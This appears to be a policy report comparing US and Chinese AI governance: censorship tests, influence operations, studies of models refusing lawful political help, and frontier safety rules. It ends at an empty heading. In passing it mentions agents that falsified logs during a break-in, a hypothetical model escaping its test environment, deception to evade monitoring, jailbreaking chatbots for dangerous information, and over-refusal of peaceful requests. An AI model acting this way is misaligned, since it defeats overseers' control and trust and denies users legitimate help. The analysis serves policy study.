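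The 90 per cent pass mark is lenient enough that a chatbot could pass while giving an unacceptable answer to every political question. Only 150 questions in the bank are political, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 75 of them. A chatbot that got all of those wrong but made no other mistakes would score about 92.5 per cent.

The refusal test is stricter. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the three political risks. If the bank had exactly 500 questions, 60 of them on these risks, a model that answered all 60 would probably refuse only about 88 per cent of the bank, below the required 95.

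The final test prevents companies from training their models to refuse all political questions. A model has to answer at least 95 per cent of a separate set of ordinary questions, which covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The start-up therefore has to build a chatbot that answers questions about the Party in ways regulators will accept.

After launch, the company must update its keyword library at least once a week and reassess the model whenever it makes an important upgrade. It must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

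How strictly companies follow these rules is uncertain. The standard applies the 90 per cent test to the model's unmodified output, so filters added around the model should not count. Yet Woo reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers may have tested models from before the standard took effect, or companies may have relied on such filters despite it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also questions how far companies will follow such standards while rushing to release new models.

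The rules affect the chatbots people use. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three leading Chinese chatbots as strictly following official narratives. Researchers also told Woo that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography than American ones. But Sheehan said recent tests had found the Chinese chatbots easier to trick into giving dangerous information when people asked in English.

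### Does this fear make Beijing cautious about AI?

These rules might suggest that Beijing is cautious about AI as a whole, since a government that cared only about winning the AI race would have fewer of them. Companies spend money on filtering and testing that they could have spent on improving their models, and Woo suggests Chinese developers could find it harder to keep up with American ones as AI grows more sophisticated.

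But some officials also fear that excessive regulation would leave China with "second-tier" status in AI, according to Woo and Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). The change in the rules on companion chatbots suggests the same concern. The draft covered AI that engaged in "emotional interaction", which the Carnegie Endowment noted might include nearly every chatbot. The final version covers only continuing emotional interaction and explicitly exempts customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research. Even the regulator's December 2025 draft had promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision of the industry, in the same article that mentioned preventing abuse and loss of control.

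The binding content rules also apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public. A laboratory could train a far more capable model for its own research without putting it through the political tests. Basing so much regulation on public access suggests that Beijing is worried about AI's influence over its citizens rather than about powerful AI in general. China addresses catastrophic risks in a separate set of documents.

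Beijing is much less hesitant in its economic policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI throughout society. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, described a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to more uses for AI, which encourage further innovation. It wanted safety built into this cycle so that the industry could keep growing. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, the internet regulator has gone further, suggesting that technologies including AI could transform China's place in the world as the Industrial Revolution transformed Britain's.

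The Party sees economic growth as part of stability. A more productive economy can pay for pensions and hospitals as the workforce shrinks, and technological success supports the claim that the Party has made China strong. If Washington asked Beijing to slow AI development, Chinese leaders would have to weigh the danger of a powerful model against the political harm of weaker growth and the risk of depending on American technology.

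### AI as a tool of control

The Party also expects AI to help it govern. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* encourage central and local government offices to use AI for paperwork and for predicting natural disasters and market movements. According to the summary by CSET's translators, they also encourage its use for more effective surveillance. A police department could use a language model to search and summarise its camera footage and records, which would let one officer monitor many more people.

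AI can similarly strengthen censorship. People have often avoided keyword filters by using puns or indirect references, but a language model can flag a post for its meaning even if it contains no banned word. The national standard already calls for companies to use classifiers that cover all 31 risks, so one AI system checks the output of another. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that a state research institute has built a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts for testing models.

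Zhang and Xu warn that AI could weaken support for the political system, but they also recommend using it to protect that system, because it can track what the public wants and show how well policies are working. These two views are consistent if the Party can keep the technology under its own control. Wider use of AI could then make the regime safer, while a few tools outside official supervision could make it less safe.

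That condition may be hard to meet. If a city government used a model to identify likely protests, and the model gave misleading results or concealed its mistakes, officials could miss a real threat or create one by arresting the wrong people. The regulator shows some awareness of this problem, since its guide warns offices not to adopt models carelessly and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. Shared systems are easier to supervise, but a hidden fault in one could affect every office that uses it.

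## Does Washington share the concern about political stability?

American politicians also worry that AI could unsettle their country, but their fears mostly differ from the Communist Party's. The Party wants to stay in power, whereas the US Constitution protects elections that incumbents can lose and the right to campaign against them. A few threats, such as fraud with cloned voices, hurt both countries in much the same way. But a chatbot that helps citizens organise against their government is a danger to the Party, while many Americans would call it useful.

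### What counts as stability

The US president's party lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026. By American standards the system worked, because the vote passed without major disruption. China's doctrine of political security, by contrast, is meant to prevent a comparable defeat for the Communist Party.

The United States and China could agree to prevent "AI-enabled instability" and have almost entirely different events in mind. If someone used a chatbot to write a leaflet demanding the national leader's resignation and to plan a peaceful march, American law would protect both the leaflet and the march, but Chinese officials could treat either as subversion. American officials would, however, want to stop someone from using AI to send voters a false polling date.

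The Trump administration also has views about what chatbots should say. Its 2025 AI strategy included measures to limit "woke" algorithms, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. But American companies can still sell a model that criticises the president, whereas a Chinese company could not offer the Chinese public one that criticised Xi.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Most of the political deepfakes that researchers found in the midterms were American. By the last weekend of the campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified nearly 300 AI-generated ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Many of the ads carried no notice that AI had produced them, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters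 ahead of US midterm elections* (2026).

One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible. Both men won, but Democrats did well across the country, and the two might have won by more without the advertisements. An agreement with China would do nothing about such advertisements, and some of the politicians who would have to restrict them benefit from them.

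Foreign governments also interfered, Russia more conspicuously than China. Texas Public Radio's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers traced them to Storm-1516, a Russian group that often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. A new account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 automated accounts shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos further.

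China also wanted to influence the vote, but it was less active than Russia or Iran and more careful to avoid exposure, according to a New York Times report relayed in Зеркало.az's *Кремлевские "тролли" готовят новую попытку повлиять на выборы в США 2026 года*. Before the election, the research company Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts on X, which got most of their attention from their own circles.

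Washington's actions suggest less concern than its warnings do. The federal government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, CNA reports. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has warned that the federal cybersecurity agency no longer gives state and local governments the support it gave in earlier elections, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says* (2026).

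### Unrest, company power and jobs

Fakes can also inflame a crisis already under way. After immigration agents killed Renee Nicole Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, social media filled within hours with AI-generated images and clips of events that never happened, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. One clip falsely showed Good driving into the agent who shot her. A fake image showed Pretti on his knees with a pistol pointed at his head.

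The clip of Good would help the government's defenders, and the image of Pretti would anger its critics. Officials who could remove anything that "undermines stability" might remove only the image. A rule against fabricated evidence would cover both, and the government could not use it to suppress genuine footage of a shooting.

Some Americans worry that a few AI companies will gain too much political power and buy influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Leading the Future is a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Standard says it reportedly spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in a congressional primary, because he had sponsored an AI safety law. The Party would be more troubled by a company that its officials could no longer command. Giving the state more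 control over AI companies would ease the Party's concern, but in the United States it could give whoever held office a dangerous tool.

An American president could lose the next election over mass unemployment without the constitution being overthrown. Chinese workers cannot vote the Communist Party out, so its leaders have more reason to fear that unemployed people will protest.

### Chinese influence operations

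Much of the public evidence that Chinese operators use AI to influence foreigners comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask ChatGPT to do. In June 2025, the company said that four of the ten malicious operations it had disrupted in the previous three months probably originated in China (GBH, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, 2025).

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more recent groups of accounts. The first posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The second produced cartoons attacking American tariffs, with instructions to show Trump but never Xi. Its users wrote like people connected to China's public security system,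 though OpenAI could not identify their institution.

Neither group seems to have persuaded many people. Most of the posts that OpenAI found received little or no response, and the company put the tariff campaign in the lowest of six categories for impact. OpenAI also has a stake in the matter, because it needs data centres and because the second group was connected to accounts spreading false claims about how OpenAI handles user data. Americans who oppose data centres for their own reasons should not be blamed for a Chinese company's fake accounts.

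The data centre campaign shows how American and Chinese ideas of interference differ. The operators linked to genuine news articles, and an Ohio resident could lawfully have posted the same complaint. Washington objected to people working for a foreign government pretending to be Americans. Chinese rules on subversion apply to the message itself, even if a Chinese citizen posts it under their own name.

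OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more serious case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

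The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and people impersonating US officials. Many of the targets were Chinese dissidents abroad. The scale may be exaggerated, since the reports described the operation's own achievements, but OpenAI did find a small number of posts using one of the campaign's hashtags. The operators also ran Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, where no American company could monitor them. The failed campaigns that OpenAI catches may therefore be a poor guide to what such operators can do.

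### Beijing's accusations

China's main complaint about American AI policy is that the US is trying to hold back its industry, as it was at the Geneva talks. Beijing criticized the limits on chip exports again before the September 2026 summit, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). These restrictions are real and public, but limiting chip sales is not political interference in the way that posing as a voter is.

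China's Ministry of State Security came closer to alleging interference when it warned about fabricated narratives in training data, but the presence of a forbidden idea in a Chinese model is not evidence that an American agency put it there.

Chinese officials have a better-documented reason for suspicion, which predates chatbots. In March 2024 Reuters reported, relying on unnamed former American officials, that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false online identities to turn Chinese public opinion against the government. The report does not concern generative AI, but an official in Beijing could reasonably expect an agency that had done this by hand to consider doing it with a language model.

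The published evidence of AI-assisted operations implicates China more than the United States. This may be partly because American companies and researchers study accounts on American platforms and publish what they find, while outsiders have no similar view of covert foreign activity on Chinese platforms.

### How much do Chinese models censor?

Washington's other political complaint is that Chinese models carry the Party's censorship abroad. In an independent test of this claim, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed.

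When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while none of the other models refused more than 2.8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so general weakness in the Chinese models can't fully explain it. However, seven of the nine models dated from 2023, and the comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese training data already lack much of what the censors have deleted.

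Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models with a more revealing method in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models explicitly refused the English versions.

| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
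|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals also varied with the kind of activity requested. Across all the settings, the models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in *support* of the government, but only 41.7 per cent of requests to express criticism of it without organising anyone. This fits the Party's long-standing worry about mobilisation, since people who learn to organise in support of officials could later organise against them.

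The contrast between China and elsewhere was about 42 percentage points smaller when Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. They did this in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, though the coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary. In a separate comparison of political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that they are generally stricter about politics.

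The US government runs its own tests of Chinese AI models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for these tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The State and Commerce Departments ask the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and compare the answers with Beijing's talking points, according to a government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

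CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In a later CAISI test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI used a larger set of questions the second time, so the two results are not comparable.

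The low English score is compatible with the 86 per cent refusal rate that Liu and colleagues found in English, because the two tests measured different things. CAISI measured whether a model repeated the Party's claims, while Liu and colleagues mostly asked models to help with tasks such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. A model could describe Chinese politics fairly openly to an English speaker and still refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai.

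The American government is not a neutral judge of DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" in an announcement by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. But the academic studies also found censorship, so the finding does not depend on trusting the government. Censorship may also have become a lower priority for the government. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported the model's abilities and cost but no censorship score.

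### American models are affected too

Buying American models does not entirely solve the problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in a widely used training dataset. The researchers then trained one of Meta's open models on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. It gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time.

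The researchers could not inspect the training of commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in two languages. Claude Opus gave a more favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88.2 per cent of the time. This fits the theory that state media affects the models, but it doesn't show that Beijing set out to manipulate them. Chinese speakers in the United States are most at risk. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of such bias in every model tested, and warns that censorship meant for people in China can reach the diaspora through these models.

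American developers may also be applying other countries' speech laws outside those countries. In tests run from Australia, Meta's Oversight Board found that ten commercial models, including DeepSeek's, refused on average 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those involving freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers about Trump and none of the five about Xi.

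American and Chinese interests are opposed here, because each country objects to what the other would do to address its concerns. If Washington persuaded developers to make their models answer frankly about China, those models would break Chinese content rules. Beijing can also find support for its fears in the results of Liu and colleagues, in which American models explicitly refused only about a quarter of the requests for political help in China. An American chatbot freely available there could therefore assist with the sort of organising that the Party tries to prevent, even if nobody in Washington planned it.

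### Where a joint standard could work

Fraud is the most promising overlap. Scammers can clone a relative's voice to steal from people in either country, and may operate from a third. According to Global Times, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation with the United States against telephone and online fraud had already produced results and could go further. A joint standard could cover cloned voices, fake identity documents and the evidence police need to ask each other for help. Requiring each request to identify a victim and a financial loss would keep the standard from endorsing censorship. Without that requirement, Chinese police might describe an exiled activist's fundraising as fraud.

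Labels on synthetic media would be harder to agree on, although China already requires them and many American political advertisements lack them. The two countries could adopt a common technical mark that lets phones and websites detect AI-generated images. Unlike China's traceable labels, the mark should not identify the user, or police could use it to find the author of a satirical cartoon about Xi. Each government could still decide what to do about the content, but groups like Storm-1516 would leave the mark off.

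Protecting children requires even less agreement. American officials could borrow the child-safety parts of China's rules on companion chatbots without the accompanying ban on "historical nihilism," and regulators in both countries could compare evidence on which warnings work and at what age. Both countries would need to be careful about age checks, because a system that linked every conversation to a real name would let the authorities see what each person had asked.

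Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre CISS, said the AI dialogue might eventually cover labour-market disruption and youth employment, according to Dawat Media 24. Officials could agree on how to count jobs lost to AI, or compare which retraining programmes helped people find work. This would be more an exchange of evidence than a standard, and it need not involve censorship. It would become objectionable if "managing disruption" included tracking laid-off workers who might protest.

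A promise not to use AI to interfere in each other's politics would address the grievance most directly, but the two sides would first have to agree on what interference means. Beijing might count an American broadcaster's reports in Chinese, or a chatbot that answers truthfully about Tiananmen, as interference. Washington could not accept that definition without helping to suppress lawful speech.

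A narrower promise could avoid this problem. Each government could promise that its agencies and contractors would not use AI to pose as the other country's citizens or to fabricate recordings of that country's officials and candidates. This would not restrict journalists, activists or companies speaking for themselves. The promise would still be difficult to check, because operators could run open-weight models privately. The operators in the data centre campaign also seem to have worked for a contractor whose clients were provincial authorities, so Beijing could deny knowing about such an operation, perhaps truthfully. The promise might be useful as a basis for complaint when someone was caught, but neither government should cut its defences because of it.

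### Would cooperation strengthen repression?

An opponent of these talks could object that the United States should not help Beijing with "stability" at all. If American experts helped a Chinese ministry detect networks of fake accounts spreading rumours about a bank, the ministry could use the same software to find real people arranging a strike. The refusals that Liu and colleagues recorded make this worry more concrete, because they show that Chinese models treat even peaceful, pro-government organising as sensitive.

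OpenAI's investigations strengthen the objection. One user in the tariff campaign asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect social media posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts about risks. ChatGPT gave only general advice about storing data. In its June report, OpenAI also says that Chinese government bodies had earlier sought help with a proposal to track the travel of people they classed as high-risk and connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists more effective censorship and surveillance among the risks of Chinese AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times named mass surveillance as a potential flashpoint between the two countries.

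Even if Washington only signed a statement about protecting "political stability" from AI, Chinese officials could cite it when they closed a critic's account. American negotiators can reduce this risk by naming the specific act they want to prevent, such as voice fraud, and leaving out the word "stability".

A supporter of the talks could reply that the Party's fears are useful even without Washington's help. A government that depends on control has a strong reason to dislike an AI agent that hides what it is doing. If Beijing paid Chinese laboratories to detect such deception, Americans would be safer too, because a deceptive agent might otherwise break into an American network. Washington would not have to approve of Beijing's motive or supply any technology.

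This reply is persuasive only when the Party's fear leads to work that also protects outsiders. Much of the Party's effort goes into controlling what chatbots tell the public, and training a model to recite the official position on Taiwan may not make it any less likely to attack a hospital's computers.

Some techniques also serve both safety and censorship. Developers can use similar training to make a model refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus and questions about Tiananmen. Washington therefore has reason to be selective about what it offers. Explaining how to test whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop wouldn't help Beijing much with censorship, but a tool that sorts political posts or identifies their authors would be far more useful to the police.

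## How close are the two countries' safety rules?

China requires companies to register chatbots with the government before the public can use them. In California, a company can release a more dangerous model without permission, but it must publish its safety plans and follow them. The Chinese and US governments have also described many of the same dangers in non-binding documents, so negotiators who compare only those documents will think the two systems are closer than they are.

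### China's binding rules

China's most important binding rules for frontier models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which cover those offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the measures also set rules for handling and labelling training data, which regulators can inspect.

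China's internet regulator, the CAC, has more formal power over public chatbots than any US federal agency does. But the tests companies must pass, including the political ones, mainly cover what a chatbot says. A company could pass them without showing that its model cannot break into a power station's computers.

The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, even if the model can write computer viruses. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes provisions on AI, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The provisions are general commitments to support research, improve ethical rules and monitor risks, and set no test for a frontier model.

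China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents are stricter. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report serious incidents within four hours. This requirement would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital and disrupted its network, but not a model that deceived its testers but did no damage. Gong Ke, who urged the two governments to start using the incident channel, has also called for compulsory reporting of AI incidents, according to The Free Press Journal. This suggests that the existing rules are not enough.

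Regulators can order a company that breaks the Interim Measures to suspend its service. Other laws allow fines, which under the Cybersecurity Law can reach 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) in the most serious cases.

### The legal force of Framework 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that the Interim Measures mostly leave out, but it is not legally binding. The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0, and its standards committee, TC260, brought in 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write it, according to OhmyNews. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman described version 3.0 as a set of recommendations, ETV Bharat reported. The framework's official backing makes it a good guide to what Chinese regulators may require later.

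Some of the advice is detailed enough for engineers to use. A company should give each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's passwords and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares these steps to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee. The framework also sorts risks into five grades and proposes controlled trials in which companies that meet certain conditions could avoid some liability.

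TC260 has begun to turn this advice into more specific guides, which are not compulsory. In July 2026 it released a guide to using agents securely, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a guide to developing them.

Officials could enforce such guides by tying them to registration, as they have with the chatbot standard. But companies do not have to register models they use only internally, so a good standard for testing those models might have little effect until Beijing also requires registration.

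### The planned AI law

A national AI law could create that duty, but progress has been slow. In March 2026 the Standing Committee of China's legislature planned only "further research" on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). Two months later the State Council promised to accelerate a comprehensive law, but no such law was among the 14 drafts it planned to send to the legislature that year (translated list in National Law Review, *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026).

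On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, again promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also said the government would write safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). These rules could cover training and internal use, but they could also just add to China's existing voluntary standards.

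Officials have presented the law mainly as a way to promote AI's "healthy development", so it may do as much to support companies as to restrain them. Legal scholars have offered alternatives, including a draft from Zhejiang University that appeared in October.

### Washington's voluntary system

The federal government can test the most capable American models only if their developers agree. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. But Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it fairly easily.

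On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that added a second arrangement, for models with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold, and the developer of any model above it may choose to give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before a wider release. One earlier draft allowed 90 days, and another made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports.

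The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping a hacking test secret can stop developers from training their models to do well on it, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the government, including a Chinese negotiator, to tell how dangerous a model must be to cross the American threshold.

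The broadest federal document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for biological and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them, and a board committee is to oversee everyone involved.

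The accord's signatories say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text. For now the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have not agreed on a single way to test models. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who used different tests, and both could claim to have complied.

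The promises became somewhat easier to check on 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In January, an outsider can ask OpenAI, for example, who its auditor is, although a company that has no answer will be embarrassed but not fined.

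The United States may go further by making incident reporting compulsory. Jay Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group was considering this. He cited Anthropic agents that had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The group's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

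### California, New York and Illinois

Most of the binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. A company must follow its own framework, and the state can seek a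 penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the July break-in at Hugging Face qualified, since the agents falsified logs but injured nobody.

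New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian law closely. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. How long these laws last also depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about risk. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

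Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build better AI, but her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for compulsory rules, though Trump can still veto them.

### The two systems side by side

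| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Compulsory for many public services, with a focus on content | Federal testing is voluntary; California makes large developers disclose their own risk assessments |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | None in the Interim Measures; Framework 3.0 recommends risk grades | Large developers set their own under California's law; a classified federal threshold for hacking triggers a voluntary review |
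| Incident reporting | Serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; New York: 72 hours from January 2027 |
| Outside access during training | Regulators can inspect data and algorithms behind public services | Outside auditors under the voluntary accord |
| Open-weight release | May fall outside the Interim Measures | California applies the same disclosure duties as for other releases |
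| Penalties | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | California: up to $1 million per violation; New York: up to $3 million; none under the accord |

The row on open weights is the most relevant to rogue actors. Zhao told The Indian Express that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. If it doesn't, a Chinese company would face tougher checks for offering a model through its own website than for giving the same model to everyone. California's law does treat a download as a release, but the developer's main duty is to publish information about the model.

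### What the laboratories promise

Company frameworks fill some of these gaps, and California can now fine the largest developers for breaking theirs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a "High" model, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a "Critical" model, which could open entirely new routes, it promises safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's framework similarly defines "critical capability levels" at which a model needs more protection.

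The closest Chinese equivalent to OpenAI's framework is one that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and a more limited release. Its "red lines" mark risks that would justify suspending development or deployment. The method closely resembles OpenAI's, and both frameworks cover biological threats, hacking and AI systems that do AI research.

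But the Shanghai laboratory is a research institute, and its framework does not bind the companies whose models people download most. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published comparable frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the *anquan* pledge, which includes promises to test models and set up safety teams but doesn't specify what test result would stop a release. A Chinese company may still hold a model back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but outsiders can't predict when one will.

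American companies' commitments are more precise, but the companies write them and judge whether they have met them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer, including a Chinese one, releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. California's law wouldn't prevent this, because a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

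All these frameworks also depend on someone noticing that a model has crossed a line. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned at a forum in Hong Kong that developers may not know in advance that a model will do so. Outside testers would help, since they may try things the developer did not think of. The accord's auditors could eventually do this at the six American signatories, but the Chinese rules Zhao describes create no similar role for independent evaluators.

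### One model in two systems

Imagine that a large company in Hangzhou and another in San Francisco each train the same model. It is excellent at finding flaws in hospital networks, and it once left its test environment without being told to.

The Hangzhou company can finish training without telling a regulator about the escape if the model damaged nothing outside the company. Framework 3.0 advises the company to check the model's safety during training, but nobody can fine it for refusing. The company can then use the model to write company software, because the Interim Measures do not apply to internal use.

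The San Francisco company has slightly less freedom. California can penalise it for carrying on after such an escape if its published framework requires it to stop, but it can continue if the framework sets a higher threshold. It must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally. From 2027 an auditor hired under the accord might object to what the company is doing, but could not order it to stop.

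The Chinese system is stronger when the companies want to launch a public chatbot. The Hangzhou company needs to register first, so the CAC can hold up the launch. It is less certain that the CAC would do so over the model's hacking ability. The model might do very well on the required content tests, and officials might learn about the escape only if they asked the right question. The San Francisco company publishes a report on the model and can offer the model to federal agencies for 30 days. If those agencies find that it could shut down a hospital, they can warn the company, but the company can still legally release it the next day.

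If both companies published the weights instead, the Hangzhou company might avoid the one compulsory check that could have stopped the model, while the San Francisco company would publish much the same report as before. Neither country's rules clearly prevent the release of this model on the basis of its capabilities.

Both governments can do more than their written rules provide for. Chinese officials could call the Hangzhou company and tell it to wait, and its managers would probably obey. Washington can also hurt a company without an AI law, as the Pentagon did in March when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons. But informal pressure works only when officials know about a danger and care enough to act, and the other country cannot rely on it.

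### Are the rules converging?

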